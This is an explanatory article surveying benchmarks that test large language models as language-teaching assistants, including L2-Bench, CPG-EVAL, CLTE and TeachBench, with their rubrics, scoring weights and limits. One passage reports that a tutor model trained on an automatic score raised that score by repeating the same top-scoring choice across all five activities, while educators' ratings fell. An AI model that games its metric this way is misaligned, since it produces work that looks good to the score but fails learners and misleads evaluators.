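# Testing large language models as language-teaching assistants: benchmarks for lesson planning and learner support

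## What is a language-teaching benchmark, and why are general AI tests not enough?

A language-teaching benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare how well AI models help people teach or learn a second language. These are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text in reply to a request. A second language (L2) is any language a person learns after their first (L1), so English is an L2 even for a Brazilian who learned Portuguese first and Spanish second.

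Teachers use the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) to describe a learner's level. It has six levels, with A1 and A2 for beginners, B1 and B2 in the middle, and C1 and C2 at the top. A learner at A1 can give their name, say where they live and ask someone else the same, if the other person speaks slowly and is willing to help. A learner at C1 can follow a long, demanding article, notice what the writer implies, and write a well-organised response that argues against it. The right response to nearly every request to a language teacher depends on the learner's level, because a text that challenges a C1 learner is useless to an A1 learner.

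Each task (or item) in a benchmark is a single request to the model, such as planning a 45-minute lesson on ordering food for a class of A1 adults. If a question has one right answer, a short program can mark it. A lesson plan has no single right answer, so benchmark designers write a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points, such as whether the plan gives learners time to speak. People can apply a rubric, but marking a thousand tasks for several models is a lot of work, so designers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that checks each answer against the criteria.

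A single-turn task consists of one request and one answer. A multi-turn task is a conversation, which is closer to tutoring. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a good reason for the extra work of multi-turn testing in *ELBench*, a benchmark for models used in education generally: pacing, reacting to a student's wrong step, and holding back the answer until the student finds it appear only over several turns.

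### What teachers and learners ask for

*How can we decide whether an AI tool or system is effective* (Knight, 2026, Oxford University Press) gives typical examples of what teachers want from these tools, such as a worksheet on a grammar point, a test of a listening skill or a lesson plan for a set of vocabulary. This output is teacher-facing, so a professional reads it first and can reject it. Learners also use the models directly, to practise conversation or to get an email corrected, and nobody checks the reply before they rely on it. Knight notes that acting as a conversation partner comes so naturally to human teachers that frameworks for their training need not mention it. A list of what an AI system must be able to do, however, has to include it.

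Claims that many people use LLMs for language learning are easier to find than figures. In *L2-Bench*, the most detailed benchmark in this field, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) rank language learning among the most common uses of LLMs and among the least evaluated, but give no count for either. The available figures indicate possible demand and the number of products, not how many people use them. *L2-Bench* reports that English is the most-studied second language in 79% of countries, which is why the benchmark began with English. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) report that their organisation, AI-for-Education, had mapped over 280 AI products for education across all subjects.

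### Knowing, doing and getting someone to learn

Suppose an A2 learner writes "Yesterday I go to the market." In a knowledge test, the model would choose the best of four possible teacher responses. In a performance test, it would write the feedback itself. In a learning study, researchers would check whether the learner writes "went" the following week.

A model can do well on the knowledge test because it only has to recognise the right answer, and then write feedback full of grammatical terms that an A2 learner cannot understand. It can also write feedback that experienced teachers admire but that the learner copies out and soon forgets. Each test that comes closer to the learner measures something the previous one left out.

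Lelièvre and colleagues built the Pedagogy Benchmark, a knowledge test, from exams that the Chilean education ministry uses to decide how teachers progress in their careers. They extracted 9,978 multiple-choice questions from 192 exam papers, used a language model to translate them from Spanish into English, and removed duplicates. A teaching expert then dropped questions that covered only subject content or made sense only in Chile. A final filter left 1,143 questions, 920 on general teaching and 223 on special educational needs. One question asks which preschool child shows an ability to communicate the properties of natural things. The correct answer is a girl who rubs seeds in her hands and says "Prickly", and one of the wrong options is a boy who draws stones of different sizes. The model being tested sees three solved examples and replies with a single letter.

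Across 97 models, scores on the general questions ranged from 28%, barely above guessing, to 89% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chilean teachers would score about 50%, according to an estimate based on the results of more than 25,000 of them. This comparison probably favors the models. No record exists of how teachers did on each question, so the team gave every question the average mark of the exam paper it came from. They also deleted roughly a tenth of the questions after most of a sample of 36 models got them wrong and the team found that they had bad grammar or more than one defensible answer. The deletions were reasonable, but the teachers' averages still include the deleted questions.

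Models have since come close to full marks on this sort of exam. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, collected 10,012 questions from teacher-entry exams in the United States, China and India, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.5%. They present the exams as a proxy for competence and say the scores do not show that a model is ready for use in schools. For a language teacher, the more useful finding is that every model did better on general principles of teaching than on how to teach a particular subject.

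Two tests from 2025 measure models' knowledge for teaching Chinese as a second language. *CPG-EVAL* (Wang, 2025) tests whether models know the grammar that teachers of Chinese need. Smaller models handled single examples but struggled with several at once, or with examples chosen to confuse them. Larger models did better on the confusing examples but still made many errors. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) reports that on the other test, CLTE, models fell below the standard of human teachers in explaining language and grammar. Today's models would very likely score higher on both.

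Higher scores would still leave much unknown. Lelièvre and colleagues concede that a multiple-choice question can test whether a model picks the best strategy from a list, but not whether it can write a new lesson plan or explain an idea in conversation.

### Tests of performance

L2-Bench tests LLMs' performance on 1,000 tasks that imitate the work of language professionals. The tasks cover twelve areas of competence, from planning lessons to giving feedback, and an LLM judge marks the answers against rubrics. All the tasks are single-turn. In *Which LLM do you think is best for language learning?*, Knight and Edgell (2026) plan to add multi-turn tasks and expect these to be much harder for models. Edgell and colleagues explicitly exclude the question of whether teaching with the help of an LLM leads to better learning.

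There is some direct evidence that the models with the most subject knowledge are not always the best at teaching tasks. *OpenLearnLM Benchmark* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored seven models separately on knowledge and on practical educational tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came last on subject knowledge, with 66.3% of multiple-choice questions right, and first on practical skill, with an average of 8.82 out of 10. The evidence is limited because the weakest model on practical skill still averaged 8.24, and a language model both wrote the practical tasks and marked the answers. Still, a buyer who looked only at the knowledge score would have ranked the model with the highest practical score last.

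Performance scores also have a weakness, because training a model to raise them can lower educators' ratings of its work. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) built a score, from −1 to +1, for how well a tutor's choices fit the learner's situation. For each imaginary learner, the model designed a sequence of five activities and made five choices about each activity, such as how difficult to make the content and how much support to give. They then trained an open model to correct the cases that had scored worst. The average score on those cases rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who did not know which version they were reading, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

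The trained model repeated the highest-scoring choice in all five activities. The scoring formula judged each choice separately and averaged the results, so it did not account for how a learner changes from one activity to the next. The educators noticed the repetition. Many rubrics also add up separate judgements, and a high total is weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model on that rubric.

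### Tests of learning, with and without learners

Studying real learners is slow and expensive, so *TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as the student. It breaks the syllabus of the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, into individual knowledge points and labels each of 1,089 exam questions in seven subjects with the points it requires. The student, a small and fairly weak model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first answers the questions. The model under test then teaches it the relevant knowledge points in a conversation of up to 30 turns, without seeing the questions, so it cannot simply pass on the answers. Afterwards the student answers again with access to the conversation, and the change in its accuracy is the teacher's score.

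In mathematics the student began at 60.5% and gained between 6.0 and 7.6 points, depending on the teacher. In the control condition, the student received only the list of knowledge points, with no teacher, and gained 4.4 points, so the conversation itself added between 1.6 and 3.3 points. The teachers differed very little. The best and worst were separated by fewer than three of the 166 mathematics questions, and the small student model acting as its own teacher did exactly as well as DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode on. Worked examples, a staple of human teaching, reduced the benefit. GPT-5's gain dropped from 7.1 points to 4.1 when it had example problems to use, because teacher models shifted from explaining ideas to correcting the student's attempts.

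In other subjects, the student improved after lessons in history and politics but got worse after lessons in biology, geography, physics and chemistry, by as much as 6.3 points in chemistry. Li, Song and colleagues attribute the chemistry and physics results to the complicated scenarios in those exam questions, which require more than applying a rule directly. But the student's scores also fell by 5.2 points in each of those two subjects in the control condition, where it received only a list of knowledge points and no teaching. A small model may simply answer worse when given a lot of extra text, in which case the drop is weak evidence about the quality of the teacher.

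None of the seven subjects was a language, and it is hard to see how the method would carry over to one. A model that plays an A2 learner of English already knows English, so it can only simulate a learner's mistakes and progress.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured learning gains among 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Participants took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, then took a second test with new questions. Those with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and finished within a point of those with human tutors. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared the lesson plans and practice problems that the models wrote.

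Some models that ranked low for teaching quality still matched human tutors on learning gains. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed is part of the explanation. In the mathematics section, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. These are correlations from a single hour of study by adults already literate in English. Equivalence with human tutors held for the mathematics section but not for the verbal one, the part closest to language teaching. Evidence of learning gains in a second language has to come from trials with people who are learning one.

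### Could general ability settle the matter?

One could still argue that special tests are a waste of effort because a model that is better at everything will also be better at teaching. This argument has some merit. Lelièvre and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check how closely their scores follow those on general knowledge tests, so the Pedagogy Benchmark may partly measure general exam-taking ability. Jiang and colleagues tested nine models on general ability, safety, practical teaching and broader educational judgement. Neither of the two models with special training for education came first in practical teaching or educational judgement.

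In the same study, the top six models were statistically tied on the total score, but different models led different parts of the benchmark. Models that did better on safety tended to do worse on practical teaching, with a correlation of −0.83, though nine models and 45 practical teaching tasks are too few to put much weight on that number. Still, the total score gives a school no sound basis for choosing among the top six, and general ability tests cannot help because they do not test teaching.

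### Why language is an awkward subject to test

Edgell and colleagues stress that in a language class, language is both the subject and the medium. An A2 learner given a correct explanation of the past tense in C1 English will not understand the rule or get usable reading practice. A grader who checks only accuracy would still give that explanation full marks.

Knowing a rule is also only a small part of using a language. Much of what a speaker needs is automatic and hard to put into words. Progress is uneven, so a lesson may show no effect for weeks and then a large one. Asking the learner to state the rule on the day of the lesson would miss most of this.

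A teaching question can also have more than one good answer. When a learner says "Yesterday I go to the market," one teacher repeats the sentence correctly and carries on talking, another asks "When was this?" and waits, and a third explains the irregular verb. Any of these may be right, depending on whether the lesson is about fluency or accuracy. Knight reports that human evaluators often disagreed when they scored early L2-Bench answers, and that feedback and assessment were among the hardest areas to score consistently.

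Speaking a new language badly in front of other people is embarrassing, and a learner's anxiety, motivation and sense of identity also affect whether they keep trying. A reply that corrects every mistake in a nervous beginner's first paragraph may get the grammar right and still lead the beginner to stop writing.

Test designers have mostly kept to the parts of the subject where these difficulties are mildest. Edgell and colleagues say that existing datasets concentrate on grammar correction, reading comprehension, essay scoring and vocabulary separately, and leave out the ability to combine them to communicate.

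## Which teaching abilities should a benchmark test?

In *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education*, Edgell and Kennedy (2026) argue that existing tests are too narrow, because a model could correct grammar, score essays and choose vocabulary well and still be no help in planning a course. They argue that a benchmark should start from the whole job of a language professional. L2-Bench developed from this argument.

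Edgell and colleagues call the job "second language learning experience design". The term covers everyone who deliberately shapes how people learn a language, including classroom and online teachers, writers of textbooks and tests, and teacher trainers. The benchmark divides the job into 12 competencies, meaning professional abilities such as planning a lesson, with 31 sub-competencies between them. Each competency has about 83 of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks.

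### The twelve competencies

Edgell and colleagues number the competencies from 1 to 12 without grouping them, but they fall fairly naturally into five kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Competency | Sub-competencies | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Create a course plan | 3 | Choosing learning goals and ordering them into units and lessons |
| Planning | Plan a lesson | 2 | Choosing and ordering activities, finding or writing materials |
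| Planning | Plan an activity | 6 | Picking the type of activity, the amount of support, the instructions and the answer key |
| Presenting | Manage activities in class | 2 | Checking that learners follow the instructions, forming pairs and groups |
| Presenting | Present language points | 1 | Explaining what a piece of language means and how to use it |
| Interacting | Act as a conversation partner | 2 | Staying in role, noticing when the learner is struggling |
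| Assessing | Evaluate a learner's performance | 1 | Giving a mark, a CEFR level or a simple "OK" |
| Assessing | Give feedback | 5 | Finding errors and their causes, choosing which to mention, suggesting practice, praising |
| Assessing | Track progress | 2 | Collecting results over time and finding patterns in them |
| Assessing | Create assessments | 3 | Choosing what to test, designing the questions, writing the mark scheme |
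| Supporting | Manage social and emotional needs | 2 | Noticing boredom, confusion or anxiety and responding to it |
| Supporting | Support teachers' development | 2 | Evaluating a colleague's teaching and giving advice |

Planning and assessing make up seven of the 12 competencies and 22 of the 31 sub-competencies. Most of that work happens outside the lesson, on paper or a screen, and is the kind of work that a single written answer can show best.

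Edgell and colleagues define what L2-Bench treats as good teaching through 72 criteria attached to its sub-competencies, not through the headings alone. A course plan should return to earlier learning goals in later units. If the teacher has supplied too little information, the model should point this out and state its assumptions in the plan. Feedback should cover only the errors that matter most for the learner's goal, so an answer that accurately lists all fourteen mistakes in a beginner's paragraph would fail that criterion.

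*Ceci n'est pas une explication* (2026), which documents early work on the feedback part of L2-Bench, explains why an accuracy score alone cannot show whether feedback on a learner's language is good. Besides correctly judging right and wrong, the feedback has to suit the situation, help the learner develop and take account of how the learner will feel.

Much of the list would suit a teacher of any subject. Edgell and colleagues give the example of a geography teacher who starts with recognising map symbols and works up to independent map reading, much as a language teacher moves from presenting a grammar point to guided practice and then free use. The parts specific to language are in the sub-competencies and criteria, which draw on ideas such as interlanguage, the learner's own in-between version of the new language. Edgell and colleagues therefore doubt that swapping the topics would turn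 L2-Bench into a geography benchmark.

### Where the list came from

Before they looked at education at all, the L2-Bench team studied AI benchmarks in medicine. They concluded that recalling facts is a poor stand-in for professional judgement. They then compared several frameworks that language professionals already use:

- the CEFR;
- the teacher training framework of Eaquals, a European association for the quality of language services;
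- the Cambridge English Teaching Framework;
- the British Council's framework for teachers' professional development;
- a framework by Sandy Millin for people who write teaching materials.

The team looked for abilities that came up in several of these instead of adopting any one whole. They favored abilities that a person cannot simply look up, because they expected questions about easily found knowledge to do little to distinguish models. The very high scores on teacher-entry exams in the previous section support this expectation.

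Edgell and colleagues also drafted tasks before they settled the definitions. Someone who writes a task on giving feedback has to decide, for example, whether a competent answer should explain why the learner made the error, mention every error or offer an exercise. Edgell and colleagues report that questions like these exposed gaps and vague wording in the early definitions, so they rewrote the list repeatedly. This method brings out distinctions such as the separate sub-competencies for diagnosing errors, choosing which to mention and suggesting practice.

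Drafting for AI systems also meant adding conversation practice. Knight pointed out that frameworks for human teachers leave it out because people can already hold a conversation. Edgell and colleagues list the skills involved as taking turns, responding suitably and offering encouragement, and a model may lack any of these. For example, an A2 learner who wants to practise ordering food might ask the model to play the waiter. The model might take the order and then add a paragraph on why "I would like" is more polite than "I want". A teacher playing the waiter would save that comment for later, and L2-Bench takes points off for such explanations. Its other criteria for conversation include using the language the learner is practising, taking account of what the learner said earlier, and switching to simpler English or the learner's L1 when the learner is lost.

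A benchmark built this way will miss an ability if all the frameworks leave it out and nobody on the team notices. The 221 practitioners who later checked L2-Bench rated how realistic its tasks were and how adequate its criteria were. Such ratings can expose an unrealistic task, but they are a poor way to find an ability that the tasks don't cover.

### Two requests from the benchmark

Edgell and colleagues publish two sample tasks that show how wide the range is. In one, a lesson-planning task, a teacher gives the model a text of about 250 words on the use of AI in music and asks for a 45-minute lesson built around it for a class of B1 teenagers.

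In the other, a learner reads, writes and understands English well but panics when speaking it, especially in front of other people, and wants to know why. This belongs to the social and emotional competency. The learner gives no age, level or first language, and the model gets only one reply, so it cannot find out these details before answering.

A benchmark of grammar and vocabulary would leave out the learner's question because it is not about English. Language teachers hear this question often, and a poor answer could put the learner off speaking altogether. A test that claims to cover language teaching should include it.

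### Depth instead of breadth: a grammar test for teachers of Chinese

CPG-EVAL, by contrast, tests a single ability thoroughly. Wang starts by asking whether a sentence contains a particular grammar point. An English equivalent would be asking whether "She left a will" contains the future tense with "will". A teacher who got that wrong could not choose sentences for a worksheet on the future tense or work out which rule a learner had broken.

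Wang took 739 grammar points from a manual that accompanies China's official standards for learners of Chinese. The manual gives nine example sentences for each point. Models may have seen these in training, so Wang used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite them, and three native speakers checked the results. From this material Wang built 43,888 questions, and then a sample of 5,915 that people could also answer. The questions come in five types:

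- judging whether one sentence contains a grammar point;
- judging nine sentences, one after another;
- matching a sentence to one of five grammar points with similar descriptions;
- matching a sentence to one of all the grammar points in the same category, sometimes as many as 56;
- judging ten sentences, some or all of which look as if they contain the point but do not.

The last type uses traps such as *huì*, which means "can" but is also the first syllable of *huìyì*, "meeting".

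Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 84.8%, compared with 96.3% for four native speakers with master's degrees in linguistics. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro, scored 95.0%, outscoring one of the native speakers. When all ten sentences were traps, the native speakers got 93.4% right and the models 63.9%, and three small models scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

The models tended to find grammar points in sentences that did not contain them. All of them reported the pronoun "I" (*wǒ*) in a sentence that contained only "we" (*wǒmen*) and the plural "you". All of them also reported the adverb *zǎowǎn*, "sooner or later", in a sentence about a grandfather who walks in the park, where the word means "morning and evening". A teacher who asked such a model to find every example of a grammar point in a reading text could get a list with several wrong entries, which a learner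 would probably not notice. For small models, Wang suggests submitting the sentences one at a time instead of in a batch.

Newer models would probably avoid many of these traps. The more lasting limitation, which Wang acknowledges, is that matching sentences to grammar points is a skill teachers need, but it is not teaching. The human results support this. The participant with eight years of experience teaching Chinese scored 97.2%, and the linguist who had never taught scored 94.3%. Since their scores were so close, a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would teach.

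### Knowledge, an exam and a simulated student

The Chinese Language Teaching Evaluation (CLTE), from *Can Large Language Models Be Good Language Teachers?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), combines 1,200 questions of basic knowledge, mostly from entrance exams for master's degrees in teaching Chinese, with 1,044 questions from the official certification exam for international teachers of Chinese. The certification questions come with a passage to analyse. In one question, the passage is a dialogue in which a manager asks a teacher what time she gets up, and the model must identify the grammar point the lesson most likely teaches, which is expressions of time.

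The third component is meant to measure teaching itself. The model being tested receives a short text and guidance from a teacher's manual, then writes an explanation for students, for example of the word *shùnxī*, "the blink of an eye". Five older, weaker models act as the students and answer 120 multiple-choice questions written for learners of Chinese, once without the explanation and once with it. The tested model's score is the rise in the students' average score.

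Xu and colleagues also tested five specialists with at least a master's degree in teaching Chinese, and five people from other fields. Both groups answered 10% of the knowledge and exam questions and wrote explanations for 30% of the teaching materials.

| | Basic knowledge | Certification exam | Simulated students' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | – | 65.8% |
| People from other fields | 61.3% | 64.1% | 69.1% |
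| DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall | 86.9% | 76.7% | 69.9% |
| Specialists | 97.6% | 96.5% | 75.0% |

The specialists were well ahead in 2025. The gap in knowledge has probably closed since, given how well newer models do on other teacher exams. The specialists' lead in the teaching component is more interesting, but it rests on about 36 sets of materials, and a five-point difference there is roughly two questions per simulated student.

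That component also barely separated the models. On basic knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 35.4% and DeepSeek-R1 86.9%. Yet the simulated students scored between 66.5% and 70.1% whichever model taught them, a spread of about four questions out of 120. Knowing a subject and teaching it may be different skills, but it is at least as likely that the measure is too blunt to detect differences in teaching. The simulated students were Chinese models that already knew Chinese and got two-thirds of the questions right without help. An explanation can remind such a student of a rare meaning, but the student's score cannot show whether a real beginner would have understood the explanation.

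The length of the explanations suggests the same thing. DeepSeek-V3 wrote notes averaging about 156 characters, laid out like dictionary entries, and raised the students' scores by 3.6 points. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote more than three times as much, in ordinary prose, and raised scores by 4.2 points. Notes like dictionary entries may be enough for a language model acting as a student, but a teenager in a first Chinese course would probably need more.

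CLTE extends the simulated-student method to language teaching, but the doubt raised about that method in the previous section still applies. CLTE also leaves out the conversation that Li and colleagues built into TeachBench, so the teacher writes one explanation and gets no reply.

### How much of the job does L2-Bench cover?

A good test of language teaching must check at least whether the model is accurate about the language, can prepare usable lessons and materials, and can respond to learners, including when they speak. Its tasks should also reflect the mix of people who use the model. L2-Bench tests preparation well, and far better than either Chinese test, but it meets the other requirements less consistently.

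Eight criteria apply to every task on presenting a language point. They assess qualities such as whether the explanation is clear, whether it covers meaning, form and use, and whether it sets the language in a meaningful situation. Surprisingly, none assesses whether the explanation is correct. Similarly, the criteria for giving feedback assess whether the response gives the likely cause of an error, but not whether it was an error. Task writers can add a criterion on accuracy, and the grader has an expert-approved answer for comparison, so a response with a gross mistake would often lose points. Still, a model with the habits that Wang found could include one wrong example in a clear, friendly, well-staged explanation and lose few points. Narrow tests like CPG-EVAL are therefore worth running alongside a broad one, and Edgell and Kennedy's argument against relying on narrow tests does not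 weaken the case for using both.

The people who make the requests are mostly teachers. Edgell and colleagues label every task with the role of the person asking:

| Who is asking | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 71.1% |
| Learner | 9.1% |
| Curriculum designer | 6.9% |
| Guide or teacher trainer | 5.5% |
| Teacher and learner together | 3.4% |
| Assessment developer | 2.9% |
| Other mixed roles | 1.1% |

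Learners make only about 125 of the 1,000 requests in L2-Bench, even when the shared tasks are included. Conversation practice and emotional support together account for about 167 tasks, so at least some of those requests come from people who are not learners. A model's total score therefore mainly measures how well it helps professionals.

For some buyers this is the right measure. Oxford University Press' *Evaluating AI Capabilities in Language Education* explains that the publisher will use L2-Bench to check the LLMs in its own products, and publishers have good reason to care about lesson plans and tests. A company whose app talks directly to learners should look separately at the learner tasks, of which there are only 91. When Edgell, Pattis and Knight (2026) released the dataset in *How capable is AI in language education?*, they described the project as a way to find out how capable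 models are "at helping someone learn a language", which is much broader than what most of the tasks test.

All the tasks are also single-turn and written. Edgell and colleagues defend this as a way to isolate the ability to produce good work from a given description. The format also makes results easier to compare, because every model answers the same request, whereas in a conversation each model's first reply would send the learner in a different direction.

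Some of the benchmark's criteria do not fit its format. One is whether a conversation partner replies without too much delay, which a written answer cannot show. Another is whether the partner simplifies its language when the learner fails to respond properly. A task can include earlier conversation, but the learner never reacts to the model's reply. Edgell and colleagues therefore say they cannot observe whether the model picks up on what the learner says, how it repairs a misunderstanding in the moment, or how it adjusts its support during the exchange. They treat low scores on conversation and feedback with caution for the same reason.

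The three benchmarks also leave out speech, though pronunciation and listening take up a large part of most language courses. A text benchmark can include a learner who panics when speaking, but not one whose listener mistakes "ship" for "sheep". Edgell and colleagues plan to add multi-turn tasks with audio, and Xu and colleagues leave conversation, error correction and adaptive feedback for later work.

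### English first, with European frameworks

L2-Bench tests only the teaching of British and American English because its designers see the greatest need there. The frameworks behind the list are European. Edgell and colleagues argue that these frameworks now describe international practice because teachers around the world have adopted and adapted them, but they also acknowledge that the frameworks may carry cultural and teaching assumptions that do not transfer.

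Xu and colleagues built CLTE from Chinese exams for teachers of Chinese. Of its 1,200 knowledge questions, 730 are about Chinese culture, world culture or communication between cultures, and only 163 are about teaching methods. The people who set those exams see a language teacher as largely a teacher of culture. None of the 31 sub-competencies in L2-Bench mentions culture, and its rubrics include culture mainly to penalize answers that would offend in a particular setting. Neither view is wrong, but a list of competencies drawn from the Chinese exams would have been different from L2-Bench's.

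The ratings used to check L2-Bench do not settle whether teaching culture affects how realistic its tasks seem. The raters lived in 45 countries, but more than half were in the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Poland or Germany. Raters in Japan found the tasks noticeably less realistic, giving an average of 3.71 out of 5 against 4.42 for the whole group. This average comes from only 30 ratings by at most six people, and Edgell and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They may be right, but with so few raters in Japan, the study could not have reliably detected a real difference in teaching culture.

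Edgell and colleagues want to extend the benchmark to other languages and to teaching traditions outside Europe. They expect planning, ordering, assessment and feedback to carry over fairly well, but are less sure about finer points that depend on the writing system, how closely spelling follows sound, and what counts as polite. For example, a teacher of Chinese has to decide when beginners should start learning characters and how many to teach each week. Teachers of English make no decision quite like it, so teachers of Chinese would have to write new tasks to test it rather than translate existing ones.

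## How do proficiency, age and setting change the tasks?

A teacher who wants a lesson on ordering food needs very different plans for eight A1 adults and for thirty A1 nine-year-olds in a room with no screen. The adults can read a menu and will tolerate a grammar table. The children need pictures, short games and instructions the teacher can demonstrate, because they will not follow an explanation in English. A benchmark that used only one of these classes would provide little evidence of how a model handles the other.

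### The 33 context factors

The early version of L2-Bench varied its tasks fairly loosely, by region of the world, type of learner and reason for learning. Postgraduate students who reviewed 325 of those tasks for Edgell and Kennedy pointed out that some marking criteria depended on the situation much more than others. The team then turned to research on what teachers know. TPACK, a widely used model, divides this into knowledge of technology, teaching and subject matter, and surrounds all three with knowledge of the teacher's context.

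Edgell and colleagues used this idea to list 33 context factors, which are variables that describe the teaching situation, each with a fixed set of possible values.

| Group | Number of factors | Examples, with their values |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | 5 | Age group (pre-primary, primary, lower-secondary, upper-secondary, tertiary, adult); CEFR level (A1 to C2) |
| Purpose | 2 | Curriculum focus (general English, exam preparation, English for a job or field, a school subject taught through English) |
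| Learning context | 15 | Class size (2–3, 4–10, 11–20, 21–30, 30+); shared or mixed L1s; post-conflict or refugee education |
| Teacher | 5 | English proficiency (A2 to C1+); freedom to depart from the curriculum (full, moderate, none) |
| Resources | 6 | Textbooks (available or not); internet (in class, at home, both, varies across the class) |

Factors such as session length matter in many tasks. Others, such as how well the learners get on with each other, matter only occasionally, so the task writers used them sparingly.

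Some of the values are coarse. The only factor for the learner's first language is whether it uses the Latin script. This groups Polish and Spanish speakers together, although they need different help with "a" and "the" because Polish has no articles and Spanish does. The country named in a task will often make up for this. Session length uses the same bands as weekly hours, so 45-minute and 90-minute lessons both count as under two hours. The exact length can still appear in the request, but sorting the results by session length won't separate the two.

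### Leaving details out on purpose

Edgell and colleagues label 55.7% of their tasks as describing the situation fully, 33.1% partially and 11.2% minimally. They varied the amount of detail deliberately, because real requests vary in the same way. A teacher using a chatbot between classes may write "B1 teenagers" and leave out class size, course length and the quality of the internet connection.

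A good answer to a vague request states its assumptions. The rubrics for course plans, lesson plans and tests give 4 points for this. The shared criteria for feedback, conversation and emotional support have no equivalent, although a wrong guess can do more harm in those tasks.

In the sample task about a learner who panics when speaking English, 9 of the 40 points depend on whether the language of the answer suits the learner's CEFR level, which the learner never states. A grader has to estimate it from the learner's claim to read, write and understand English well. That is a reasonable clue, but two careful graders could settle on different levels.

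The labels can also be more precise than the request. In the other sample task, the teacher asks for a lesson for "B1 level teenagers", and the label gives their age as 15 to 18, although the teacher's message doesn't rule out thirteen-year-olds.

It is also unclear how much information the tested model receives beyond the teacher's request. To get each model's best work, Edgell and Kennedy gave it a system prompt with each task (background instructions that the user does not write) and included the teaching context there. The items in the final version still come with a system prompt, but Edgell and colleagues do not explain how much context it contains. If it includes the learners' age, the model has more information than the teacher typed, and a good answer to a vague request is less impressive.

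### The same detail changes the marking

Proficiency, age and setting each change both what the model has to write and how many points the grader gives for getting it right.

Each L2-Bench rubric combines criteria written for that task, criteria shared by all tasks of the same kind, and universal criteria that apply across the benchmark. Edgell and colleagues vary the weights of the universal criteria according to the situation.

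| What the grader checks | Heavier weight | Lighter weight |
|---|---|---|
| Answer suits the learner's age | +10 for pre-primary and primary | +5 for secondary, +2 for tertiary and adult |
| Language suits the CEFR level | +9 if the answer is for the learner | +2 if it is for a teacher or other professional |
| Answer suits other learner characteristics | +10 if the learner has special educational needs | +5 otherwise |
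| Answer suits the purpose | +10 for exams, specialised English or a subject taught in English | +5 for general English |
| Answer suits the learning context | +10 if the request describes it fully | +5 if it does not |
| Answer is culturally unsuitable | −10 if it is for the learner | −5 if it is for a professional |
| Answer is unsuitable for the teacher | −10 if the teacher is inexperienced | −5 if experienced |
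| Answer is unsuitable for the resources | −10 where they are scarce | −5 where they are plentiful |

A ninth criterion takes off 10 points for a breach of data privacy when the task involves personal data.

Most of these weights make sense as judgements about harm. A teacher can simplify a sentence that is too hard for the class, but an A2 learner given the same sentence is stuck. An experienced teacher can usually rescue a plan that does not suit them, while a new teacher may not see the problem until the lesson is going wrong. The penalty for unsuitable resources addresses a tendency Knight and Edgell describe, in which models respond as if reliable internet and plentiful equipment were available. Schools without these resources cannot use plans that depend on them.

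The weights also affect the score, which is the points earned as a share of the positive points available. If a lesson plan earns 48 of the 60 points for everything except age, it scores 80% before age is counted.

| Class | Points for age | Total available | Score if the plan suits the age | Score if it does not | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 10 | 70 | 82.9% | 68.6% | 14.3 points |
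| Secondary | 5 | 65 | 81.5% | 73.8% | 7.7 points |
| Adult | 2 | 62 | 80.6% | 77.4% | 3.2 points |

The penalty for the same failure is more than four times as large with a primary class as with adults. This is defensible because a lesson pitched at the wrong age may fail with seven-year-olds but only bore adults.

Because the age criterion counts for more with children, average scores for different ages are not strictly comparable. In the example, a plan that suits its class scores about two points more for a primary class than for adults, although the rest of the work is equally good. The weighting raises a model's average for children if the model meets the age criterion more reliably than it earns its other points, and lowers it if less reliably. Knight and Edgell report that models did worse with younger learners, and some of any such gap could come from the weights.

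The criterion for resources can only lower a plan's score. With 60 positive points available, a plan that ignores the lack of equipment in a poor school loses 16.7 percentage points, while a plan equally unsuited to a well-equipped school loses 8.3. A model that made this mistake equally often in both settings would therefore score lower in poor schools.

Both problems are fairly easy to fix. An analyst can compare how often answers pass the age criterion in each age group, or mark every task again with the same weights. Edgell and colleagues have released the tasks, rubrics and scoring software, so other researchers can do this.

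The published rules and examples also disagree. The music lesson is labelled "partial" for context, so its learning-context criterion should be worth 5 points, but the sample rubric gives it 10. The rubric also omits the age criterion, which should be worth 5 points for a secondary class. As a result, the learning-context criterion accounts for 15% of the available marks instead of about 7%. The error may be only in the printed example, but anyone who plans to rely on scores broken down by context should check the rubrics in the dataset first.

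Edgell and Kennedy had also planned to vary the weights of the criteria that tasks of the same kind share, but these weights are fixed in the final version. A lesson plan can earn 5 points for developing learners' ability to reflect on and assess their own learning, whether the learners are six or forty. Most teachers would expect much less of this from six-year-olds.

### Which learners and places do the tasks cover?

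L2-Bench covers adults and teenagers far better than young children.

| Age group | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Pre-primary | 0.4% |
| Primary | 10.6% |
| Lower-secondary | 15.1% |
| Upper-secondary | 16.8% |
| Tertiary | 13.2% |
| Adult | 32.7% |
| No age given | 11.2% |

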